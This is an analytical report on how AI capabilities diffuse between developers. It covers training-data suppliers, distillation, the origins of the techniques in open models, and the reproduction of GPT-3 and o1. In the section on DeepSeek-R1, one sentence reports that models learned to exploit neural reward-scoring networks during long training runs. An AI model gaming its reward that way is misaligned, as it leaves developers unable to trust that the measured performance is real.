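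Suppliers also carry knowledge between firms. An exclusive contract may protect a particular dataset, but the supplier still learns how to make others like it. Several laboratories mostly stopped using the data company Scale AI after its deal with Meta, because they didn't want Meta to learn which data they wanted most. Kourabi and Patel believe that another supplier, Surge, sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai as well as to American laboratories. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) says that Foody's company, Mercor, now offers developers of open models the capabilities it built for frontier laboratories.

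### What laboratories spend on data

Nobody publishes reliable totals for spending on training data. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* reported in December 2025 that investors and industry insiders put laboratories' spending at over $10 billion that year, most of it by about five companies. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue puts payments to outside suppliers in 2026 at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the cost of the laboratories' own data teams. Spending has been growing, so either the two estimates count different things or at least one is wrong by a wide margin.

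Figures for individual companies are more reliable. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. Contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Most of the money therefore pays lawyers, doctors and other experts, whom a rival with a similar budget could also hire.

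Barber and Denain report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments alone in the year from September 2025. That is about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on training in 2025. The industry as a whole still spends much less on data than on compute. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, which is several times either estimate of what all laboratories together spend on data.

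The amount developers spend on an input is a poor guide to how much it contributes. Web text cost them very little, and language models would not exist without it. DePue expects laboratories to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030 because the free supply is running out. He also expects models to become less alike, because laboratories no longer all train on much the same internet data. If he is right, a growing share of each firm's advantage will come from datasets that rivals cannot get from published papers.

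### Distillation and fast followers

A rival can still benefit from private data without seeing the dataset. It can distil the finished model by sending many questions through the API (the interface that lets other programs use the model) and training its own model on the answers. The rival's model then picks up some of what the first model learned.

In his June essay, Patel argues that data must be the real driver of progress because laggards catch up so fast. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Rivals can distil data from a public API, he argues, but they can't extract training tricks or small architectural improvements that way, so catching up would take longer if those were driving progress.

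The conclusion doesn't follow, because rivals have other ways to learn about training tricks. Patel and Han themselves found a published recipe for every year from 2019 to 2025. If rivals can find most useful tricks in papers or discover them independently, they would catch up quickly even if data contributed little. The four-month gap is evidence only against the possibility that leaders depend heavily on tricks that stay secret for much longer than four months.

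Fast followers can also get data without distillation. Kourabi and Patel think access to purchased environments played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. DeepSeek's GitHub tasks came from public code. And some models match each other too soon for distillation to explain it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, equalled Grok 3 on one measure about a week after Grok 3's release.

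Distillation happens, and lack of data seems to be one motive. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. All three are independent firms that lack the data Alibaba and ByteDance can draw from their other products. Epoch AI says a firm with less compute can become more efficient by training on the leaders' outputs, copying their innovations, or developing better algorithms and data faster than they do. It considers only the last a way to overtake them.

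One could test Patel's explanation by comparing models that anyone can use with models that a firm keeps for internal use. If rivals catch up through distillation, they should take much longer to match the internal models. They should also catch up with a firm that sells access to its models about as fast whether or not it publishes its methods. To prevent distillation, a firm would have to restrict access to its models and give up the revenue from that access.

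## Where the techniques in large models came from

Training experiments measure how much a technique helps, but they don't identify who invented it. Judging the effect of secrecy requires knowing both, because a firm has access to its own ideas whether or not they are published. Developers of open models usually publish technical reports that cite their sources, so researchers can trace many of the techniques in those models to the papers that introduced them.

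### Thirty-six techniques in two models

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced the origins of the pre-training techniques in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models when they came out in 2024, and their developers described the training in detail. Barnett, who works at MIRI, also estimated how much compute each technique took to develop, because he wanted to know whether governments could slow the discovery of new methods by limiting compute.

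He listed the techniques that the developers had used, not those that other researchers cited most. Llama 3 builds on two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 on DeepSeek-V2, so he covered all five models. He also included earlier papers that the developers cited as the inspiration for methods they had modified. His list has 36 innovations, 24 of them in Llama 3 and 17 in DeepSeek-V3. Five are in both: the transformer, rotary position encoding, the AdamW optimizer, the memory-saving method ZeRO, and byte-pair encoding, which builds a model's vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together.

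Barnett classifies each innovation as industrial or academic but does not name the firms. Adding the firms from the affiliations of the papers' authors gives this count:

| Origin | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Other firms | 14 | 9 | 20 |
| Universities | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 17 | 36 |

Three quarters of the techniques therefore came from outside the firm that used them, and most of those came from other firms. The four that Meta developed itself are an adjustment to rotary encoding for longer texts, a way of removing duplicate lines from web pages, a system for spreading a model over many chips, and the scaling laws in the Llama 3 report.

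DeepSeek's five techniques are less clearly its own. Three are its mixture-of-experts design, a compressed form of attention and a method for spreading work evenly among the experts. The other two rework outside ideas. OpenAI had published fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to fill a gap using the text on both sides, and Meta had published multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead. The list also omits the mixture-of-experts layer that Google researchers introduced in 2017, which DeepSeek's design builds on.

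Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite work from their own organization, which would make the two firms look more self-sufficient than they were. But developers can also leave routine in-house work out of a report because nobody thought of it as an innovation, which would make the firms look less self-sufficient.

### The transformer, FlashAttention and ZeRO

Barnett added up the compute for every model in Google's 2017 transformer paper, including the ablations, and got about 4e19 FLOP. The researchers trained each model on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. One H100, the chip Barnett uses for comparison, could do the same number of operations in about 11 hours at full speed. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, but its inventors needed only a small experiment to see that it worked. Seven years later Meta and DeepSeek both used it, and *DeepSeek-V4*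 (2026) describes a newer series of DeepSeek models that still uses it.

Researchers at Stanford and their colleagues published FlashAttention, a way of fitting the attention calculation to a chip's memory, in 2022. Their experiments used about 6e20 FLOP, on hardware equal to between two and three H100s. Google researchers had published a related way of saving memory in attention about five months earlier, and Barnett lists both among the sources of Llama 3. Anyone could use FlashAttention, although one might expect firms to do this kind of work privately.

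ZeRO, which Microsoft researchers published in 2019, reduces the memory each chip needs when many chips train one model together. In the simplest method, each chip gets a full copy of the model and a different portion of the text. Each chip must store the parameters, the adjustments calculated for them and the optimizer's running averages. With AdamW, these commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 160 gigabytes on each chip, twice what a standard H100 holds. ZeRO divides this data among the chips, which send each other the parts they need. With 64 chips, each stores about 2.5 gigabytes.

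Dividing the storage does not change the result of the calculation, so Microsoft's researchers did not have to train a full model to check that it was as good. They could measure memory and speed over a few steps of training, but they needed a large group of chips because the problem only arises at that scale. Barnett counts the operations they used as negligible and puts their hardware at 50,000 TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second), about 600 times what the transformer's inventors used. Nine of the 36 innovations he examines took a negligible number of operations, and most of those nine were methods for dividing work among chips.

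Meta later built its own system on the same principle, and that system is one of the four Meta techniques counted above. DeepSeek adapted ZeRO again to suit a new optimizer in its V4 series. Each firm got the idea for free but still had to write code for its own models and chips.

### What ideas cost to develop

The techniques in the catalogue differ enormously in what they cost:

| Technique | Year | Developer | FLOP | Hardware, TFLOP/s |
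|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | University of Edinburgh | 9e18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | 4e19 | 85 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Microsoft | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Stanford and others | 6e20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | DeepMind | 1.1e23 | Not given |
| Compressed attention | 2024 | DeepSeek | 1.6e23 | Not given |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Meta | 3.9e23 | Not given |

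About half of the innovations took less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett also reports that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of them. That share is probably too high, because he has hardware data for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and most of the others took a great deal of compute.

The number of operations used to develop an innovation rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that used negligible compute. Computing performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3 times a year, so researchers spent roughly twice as much on each year's innovations as on the previous year's. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about 1e24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s.

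However, developing new ideas now takes less compute relative to frontier training runs. Training compute for the largest models grew about 5 times a year, twice as fast as the compute used to develop the innovations. The eight innovations from 2024 have a median of about 1.2e23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. A firm with enough compute to train a frontier model can therefore develop many such ideas, while a university increasingly cannot. Seven of the eight came from Meta or DeepSeek, partly because a firm can use its own recent work before it has had time to adopt anyone else's.

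These figures cover only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each idea, not the earlier research that the idea built on. Papers seldom mention failed attempts, so the researchers probably used more compute than the figures show. But Barnett points out that an idea might require less than these totals, since people with fewer chips might have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

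Adopting an idea can take about as much compute as developing it. By Barnett's estimates, OpenAI used 6.6e22 FLOP for the paper on fill-in-the-middle training, and DeepSeek used 8.6e22 FLOP to validate the method for itself. Multi-token prediction, which used the most compute of any item on the list, took Meta 3.9e23 FLOP. DeepSeek used another 1.7e23 FLOP on its own version and released a model with it eight months after Meta's paper. Llama 3, which Meta released in between, did not use the method, so a rival benefited from the research before Meta's main model did. DeepSeek learned from published work what was worth testing, but it still needed to run large tests.

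### Which firms' ideas others adopted

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) is an older count that names the firms and includes some post-training methods. They took innovations from a survey of language models and traced each to the earliest paper that seemed to introduce it. Then they checked which of the ten largest publicly documented models, as of June 2023, had used it. The final list has 26 innovations.

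Google, not counting DeepMind, originated 14 of the techniques, OpenAI 5 and Meta 3. The ten models used Google's techniques 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. OpenAI built none of the ten models, so all 19 uses of its techniques were by other developers. Google built only one, PaLM, which can account for at most 14 of the 55 uses, so at least 41 were by other developers. However, three of the models came from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. Three others came from the Chinese firms Baidu, Huawei and Inspur.

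Google led in ideas but did not stay ahead in the scale of its training runs. Cottier and colleagues note that by 2023 the largest known training run was for OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI had built its models on Google's transformer.

This count doesn't measure the contribution of universities, because the researchers left out innovations with only academic authors, such as the Adam optimizer. They also found that origins can be hard to establish. For example, they credit normalization before each layer to a 2018 paper by Meta researchers. Nvidia's developers, who used a version of it, cited GPT-2 and BERT instead, and the GPT-2 paper cited earlier work on computer vision. Cottier and colleagues call their choices "somewhat arbitrary". Dropping one item, the use of examples in a prompt, would put Meta ahead of OpenAI.

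They also excluded the technique of restarting from an earlier saved copy of the model when the loss suddenly jumps during a long run, because they suspected that developers used it without saying so. Google described doing this for PaLM. Other teams may have copied it or found it themselves, and their reports would not show which. Much in-house engineering probably goes unreported in the same way, so counts based on citations will miss it.

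### Open models since 2025

Newer open models share even more of their code. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined the model designs in Transformers, Hugging Face's code library. Of the 48 language-model designs added in 2025, 39 take at least two of their three main building blocks from another model's code, compared with 2 of the 15 added in 2023. Llama is the most common source, supplying 80 of the 288 borrowed blocks in the library.

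Part of the increase comes from a change in how the library's programmers work. Around 2024 they began to write new models as edits of existing ones, and Türkoğlu cannot separate this from changes in the designs. Comparisons between individual models are easier to interpret. Apart from an optional setting that is off by default, the attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added and two changed lines, which fits Millidge's description of the two designs as practically identical. The change adds a normalization step from a 2023 paper that Alibaba's report cites. Such a small change can still matter a great deal in training, and code does not show where data or training methods came from.

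Türkoğlu also checked whether developers had tested the methods they presented as new. A sample of 40 reports contained 73 claims of a new architectural or training method, and only 19 came with a comparison that kept model size, data and training length the same. Language models coded the reports and no person has checked the results, so the exact numbers are provisional. Türkoğlu also cites earlier tests in which most proposed changes to the transformer brought no improvement when researchers tried them in one shared implementation. A successful model may therefore include several techniques that do nothing for it.

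The optimizer Muon shows that an outside idea can still spread widely. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once and makes the adjustment about equally strong in every direction. Muon came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible, and Jordan, Jin and colleagues published it with open code in *Muon* (2024). They compared it with other optimizers on a model of 124 million parameters, and their project page lists a run that matched the largest GPT-2 for $175 of compute.

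Success at that size did not prove that Muon would work in a large model. Moonshot took up the question in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) and found that two changes were needed. One was weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters toward zero. The other was a correction to the size of the adjustments. In the notation of *MeqMuon* (2026), a later paper on the optimizer, a matrix W with m rows and n columns changes at each step by:

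ΔW = −η(ρ·√max(m, n)·O + λW)

Here O is Muon's equalized adjustment, η is the learning rate and λ sets the weight decay. A typical entry of O has size 1/√max(m, n), so without the correction large matrices would change too slowly relative to small ones. The square root cancels that effect, so ρ sets the typical size directly. Moonshot set ρ to 0.2 so that the adjustments would be about as large as AdamW's.

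With these changes Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, and Liu and colleagues at Moonshot used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters. They also released their code for running it on many chips. Essential AI, an American company, separately reported in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) that Muon makes better use of data than AdamW when each step processes a very large batch of text. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.5 both used Muon, according to a post by varunneal about the contest. DeepSeek then adopted it for the V4 series, with ρ set to 0.18, and cited both the original work and Moonshot's paper. So the details that made the idea work at scale also passed between rivals, though Barnett's method would have counted only the cost of the first paper.

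The V4 series also shows why "own" and "outside" are sometimes the wrong categories. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole network. A published method called Hyper-Connections keeps several parallel copies of the signal and mixes them between layers:

X′ = B·X + C·F(A·X)

X is the set of copies before a layer, X′ the set after it, and F the layer itself. The matrix A combines the copies into the layer's input, C distributes its output, and B mixes the old copies. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training with this method often became unstable in networks with many layers. DeepSeek solved this by restricting B to matrices whose entries are never negative and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such matrices cannot amplify the signal, no matter how many are applied one after another. DeepSeek took the idea of mixing the copies from outside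 and added the restriction that made it usable in a very large model.

DeepSeek itself designed most of V4's new attention mechanism, while its post-training combines in-house and outside methods. It first trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding with its own reinforcement-learning method. It then trains a single model on that model's own answers, with the specialists as teachers, and cites outside work for this step. There seems to be no count of post-training techniques comparable to Barnett's, so it is unclear how typical this mix is.

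### Unequal ideas and untraceable ones

A simple count of techniques gives the transformer the same weight as a method for removing duplicate lines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the estimated gains up to 2023 to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, and this still holds when the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents is varied by 25%. Neither idea came from Meta or DeepSeek, so weighting the techniques by these gains would make Llama 3 look even more dependent on outside research than the simple count does. The result is less certain for DeepSeek-V3, because its own refinements to mixture-of-experts models may have produced large gains that the analysis does not cover.

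Training data is much harder to trace to its origins than architectures are. Türkoğlu judged that only 2 of the 40 reports described their data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it, although the two models that did most of the coding of the reports often gave different answers on this point. If data accounts for much of the recent progress, these catalogues give the most detail about less important sources of it.

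These lists also leave out the leading closed models. Cottier and colleagues excluded GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 because too little was public, and Barnett notes that his list misses methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep to themselves. Those firms can read the same papers, so they presumably use many of the same ideas. But the developer of an open model cannot cite a method that another firm never described, so the lists for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are little help in estimating how many important techniques the closed firms keep secret.

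## Case histories of reproducing models whose details were withheld

When a firm announces a model but withholds some of its details, rivals often try to build an equivalent, and where they get stuck is evidence of what they lacked. The two best-documented cases involve OpenAI models. In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's method but not its parameters. In 2024, it sold access to o1, its first reasoning model, but published neither its method nor its parameters.

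### The followers of GPT-3

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's architecture, size and training settings. OpenAI did not release the parameters or the training code with it, and customers could use the model only through an API. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 series of case studies by Ben Cottier, covers what followed. Cottier, who later co-wrote the count of techniques by firm, collected data on nine language models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, of whom roughly 17 had worked on large language models.

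DeepMind responded fastest, finishing Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Meta, which set out to copy GPT-3 as closely as possible, published OPT-175B after 23 months. Cottier counted OPT-175B as a successful replication because its accuracy was only about 2% worse on average over 14 benchmarks. He later commented that he would probably no longer call it one, so a true copy may take longer than 23 months.

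Publication dates can misstate how far one firm trails another, because firms don't always publish a model when they finish it. DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020 but didn't describe it publicly until a year later, so publication dates would put DeepMind 19 months behind OpenAI instead of 7. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner and that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months.

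### Compute first, expertise second

Cottier concludes that the cost of compute slowed the followers most and that a shortage of engineering expertise came next. He estimates the costs of the original and the copy as follows:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
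| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the fall came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Meta also ran its chips at 47% of their theoretical speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3, according to the firms' own figures, though Cottier is unsure whether they measured this the same way.

EleutherAI's experience fits the ranking. This collective of mostly part-time volunteers wanted to replicate GPT-3, but the cloud company CoreWeave couldn't give it enough free chips, and it ended up with a 20-billion-parameter model trained with about 30% of GPT-3's compute. By contrast, developers with modest resources quickly matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion, which Cottier points out needed about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. With newer chips as well, the run would have been about 36 times cheaper than GPT-3's.

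His evidence on expertise is weaker. He estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. But he acknowledges that salaries understate how hard it was to find people who had trained models of this size, and several experts he consulted stressed engineering skill in particular.

Compute and expertise can also replace each other. Cottier uses a simple model of the compute budget B that a project needs:

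B = K · Q · p · D / U

Here Q is the compute in the final training run, and p is the rental price per FLOP if the chips ran at full speed. U is the fraction of full speed that the team achieves. D is the fraction of the rental price that the team pays, which is lower if it owns the chips. K is the project's total compute, including failed runs, divided by Q.

With 2022 chips, Q · p comes to about $0.8 million for a model like GPT-3. Cottier's example of a leading firm has U = 0.5, D = 0.3 and K = 2, for a budget of about $1 million. A small team with some experience might manage U = 0.3, D = 0.63 and K = 5, and would need about $8.6 million. Cheaper access to chips (D) explains a factor of 2.1 of the difference, and running the chips efficiently (U) and wasting fewer attempts (K) explain the remaining factor of 4.2. These inputs are plausible guesses, but they show that a barrier measured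 in dollars of compute can be largely a lack of engineering skill.

### Why ideas ranked low

Cottier did not find that a lack of algorithmic ideas held the followers back much, mainly because most of the ideas were public. OpenAI had published the scaling laws in January 2020 and GPT-3's settings in May. He estimates that publishing such settings saves a follower about 8% of the total compute cost, because it does not have to search for them. His study therefore provides little evidence of how the followers would have fared without those papers.

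Software made less difference. OpenAI had not released or explained the tools it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia's Megatron-LM, an open program for dividing a large model among many chips, filled much of the gap. EleutherAI, Meta and others built on it. Cottier guesses that access to OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI two months but Meta only two weeks, because Meta had more people able to write such code.

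Compute was the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3 for most of the field, but not for the richest firms near the frontier. According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the benefits of scaling were so predictable. OpenAI could hardly have announced GPT-3 without revealing that insight.

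Cottier's best guess is that without the two papers, another developer would have found the scaling laws or built a comparable model after about six months. His 90% interval is wide, at 1 to 18 months, because the evidence is thin. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Another researcher thought GPT-3 had moved other laboratories toward scaling up about a year early. Cottier also compared GPT-3 with the earlier trend in training compute, which implied that a model of that size would have appeared 2 months after GPT-3 on one reading and 25 months after on another. His weighted average of these two figures and the researcher's estimate was 11 months.

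A later idea reduced the compute needed to match GPT-3. Cottier calculates that under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published in March 2022, a model as good as GPT-3 would need only 15 billion parameters and 1.05e23 FLOP, a third of the compute used for the original. EleutherAI had just trained a larger model with nearly that much compute. It would still have needed over a trillion tokens of text, but one published paper had made matching GPT-3 almost feasible for a group that previously lacked the means.

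### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it disclosed much less than it had for GPT-3. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to work through problems in a long chain of reasoning, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI published a few examples of the reasoning but otherwise showed users only summaries, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It did not describe its training problems, its learning algorithm or how it rewarded the model.

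Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the hidden method, reasoning training, improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. This estimate leaves out the extra compute that a reasoning model uses to answer. If pre-training compute kept growing at its recent rate of 5 times a year, a rival would need about 17 months to match that improvement through larger training runs alone. DeepSeek published R1, with its parameters and a detailed account of the method, four months after OpenAI's announcement.

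DeepSeek seems to have matched o1's performance without using more compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4e24 FLOP and guesses that o1 used ten times as much. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little additional compute for the reasoning training.

### What DeepSeek had to find

DeepSeek already had two of the things it needed, a strong base model and a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It had pre-trained the model, DeepSeek-V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its researchers had published the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1.

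GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other. If answer i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a question, 4 of them right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the reward. GRPO saves memory and compute by omitting this second model.

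DeepSeek had to find out whether such an algorithm could produce long, effective reasoning, and with what rewards. The answer in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was surprisingly simple. For a first model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training on human-written solutions because it suspected they would limit what the model could discover. It rewarded only a correct final answer and the right format. A program checked mathematics answers against the known result and ran computer code against tests. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit such scoring networks in long training runs.

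During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But its answers were hard to read, and individual answers mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, although the reward slightly lowered performance. Further training on selected answers and on human preferences made R1 usable for ordinary conversation.

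The reinforcement learning took little compute compared with pre-training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, they would total about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the text used to pre-train V3. Producing an answer and then training on it takes more compute than training on existing text, and the count excludes failed experiments. Still, a firm that already had a good base model had enough compute to run this stage many times, but lacked the recipe before R1.

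### What the R1 paper gave others

Other developers could take from the paper the number of answers per question, the learning rate, the length limits and the choice of reward. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried two more elaborate methods without success. One scored each step of the reasoning separately, and the other searched through possible steps, much as AlphaGo searched through moves. Both were plausible guesses about how o1 worked, so the report could save rivals from testing them first.

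Some of the useful details are very small. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Nature version of the paper, compares GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse with one of its settings at the default value of 0.95, but came close to GRPO when DeepSeek changed that setting to 1.0. A team that tried PPO with the default could have concluded that the whole approach was poor.

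Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that R1 was "quite influential" in research on reinforcement learning in language models. Developers with small budgets could also use R1 directly. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning. According to Epoch AI, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

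R1 achieved performance similar to o1's, but OpenAI has not published o1's method, so nobody outside the company can tell how similar the two methods are. R1 is also not a clear case of independent discovery, because OpenAI had already announced that reinforcement learning worked for this purpose. DeepSeek also acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3, R1's base model, may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such text in the final phase of pre-training.

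DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, months before it published the details. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the broad outline of the network but not its exact design or how DeepMind had trained it. That outline was enough for RoseTTAFold to score 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, using roughly half the training compute.

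### Failures and restarts in large training runs

Training a model takes engineering work as well as a recipe and a budget for chips. Meta was unusually frank about that work for OPT-175B, publishing the team's logbook along with the model. The run used 992 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. The team estimated that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts. After a failure that needed manual attention, engineers ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and continued from the last saved copy of the model.

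Some problems came from the training itself. When the loss suddenly rose and did not come back down, the team returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued with a lower learning rate. At one point the team switched to a different optimizer, saw no improvement and switched back. The engineers could not have learned from the GPT-3 paper which change to try on a given day.

By 2024 Meta had automated most of the recovery. Its report on Llama 3 covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, with 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of them. Meta reports that useful training still filled more than 90% of the time and that engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. If each interruption had stopped training for an hour, the run would have lost a third of its time. Llama 3's run had about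 16 times as many chips as OPT's but only four or five times as many interruptions a day, though this comparison is rough because the two teams counted differently.

Meta's report lists the causes of the failures and describes the kinds of tools its engineers built to find them. A rival can learn from it to prepare for a failure every few hours. But the rival still has to write monitoring software for its own machines and employ people who can recognize a faulty chip from a slight slowdown elsewhere in the cluster. One researcher told Cottier that a developer needs enough compute to train a model several times, because the first attempt will probably fail.

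### Low precision and communication in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's report on V3 describes engineering that got more computation out of the same chips. Developers commonly do most of the multiplications in training with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of them, which halves the memory each number takes and can double the speed of a suitable chip. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. If a few numbers in a large group are very big, those values must be spread over a wider range, and many small numbers round to zero.

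DeepSeek dealt with this by giving small groups of numbers their own scales, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also regularly added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the network in more precise formats. In trial runs, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

Communication was the other bottleneck. V3's experts are spread across many machines, so each token's data has to travel to the experts the router chose and back. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the calculations, so chips that waited for the data would have been idle about half the time. It wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which sends two streams of training text through the model in opposite directions. While the data for one stream is in transit, the chips calculate for the other. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines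 and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes further work of this kind that the reasoning stage needed. The model writes thousands of long answers, programs check them, and then the training step begins. Running a model's code against tests is slow, so DeepSeek did it while the chips were busy with other work. It moved each model out of the chips' memory once its part was done, to make room for the next. It also kept extra copies of the most heavily used experts, so that no single chip held up the rest.

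Such reports show that a firm can publish much of its engineering. The grouping of 8-bit numbers and the idea behind DualPipe take only a few pages to explain, and DeepSeek later released code for DualPipe. Some choices are less useful to other firms. DeepSeek reserved 20 of 132 units to suit its particular chips and network, and a firm with faster connections would want a different number. A researcher who had trained large models similarly told Cottier that every company has somewhat different hardware and has to design its training around it.

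### How far open models trail

A common measure of how fast knowledge spreads is the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a combined set of benchmarks and an open model matching it. In June 2026, Patel cited Epoch AI's estimate of about four months. Epoch AI described the lag in April 2026 as roughly constant, although the gap in training compute between open and frontier models had grown.

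The measure relies on release dates, which can come long after firms finish their models, as with Gopher. It covers only the skills the benchmarks test. It also depends on who chooses to release parameters. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta has moved away from its commitment to openness. If a leading developer of open models stopped releasing them, the lag would grow even if every firm knew as much as before.

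One possible reason for a short lag is that firms discover the same thing independently, because they read the same papers and run into the same problems. DeepMind's early work on scaling and DeepSeek's publication of GRPO each came before the model it later helped to match. In such cases, the follower might have caught up only slightly later if the leader had said nothing.

Hints are harder to suppress, because a firm gives them by selling its product. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which more runners achieved after the first showed it was possible. After o1, several laboratories had reason to expect that putting people and chips into reasoning training would pay off. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic did not release one until February 2025, so if the rumour is right, it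 took Anthropic many times longer to release a reasoning model than to work out how to build one.

People who change jobs can bring unpublished methods with them, including the engineering judgement that papers leave out. For example, researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a French developer of open models. Some knowledge also spreads through gossip. Epoch AI adds that people move to the richest firms too, since these pay more and can hire from everyone else. Those firms also read open developers' papers, so hiring and publication help the leaders as well as the followers. Epoch AI doubts that copying in general could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

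Distillation mostly helps firms that are catching up, and Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute they need several-fold. But a firm that wants its model to reason well across many kinds of task probably still has to build its own reinforcement learning system. OpenAI also hid most of o1's reasoning, the text that would have been most useful to copy.

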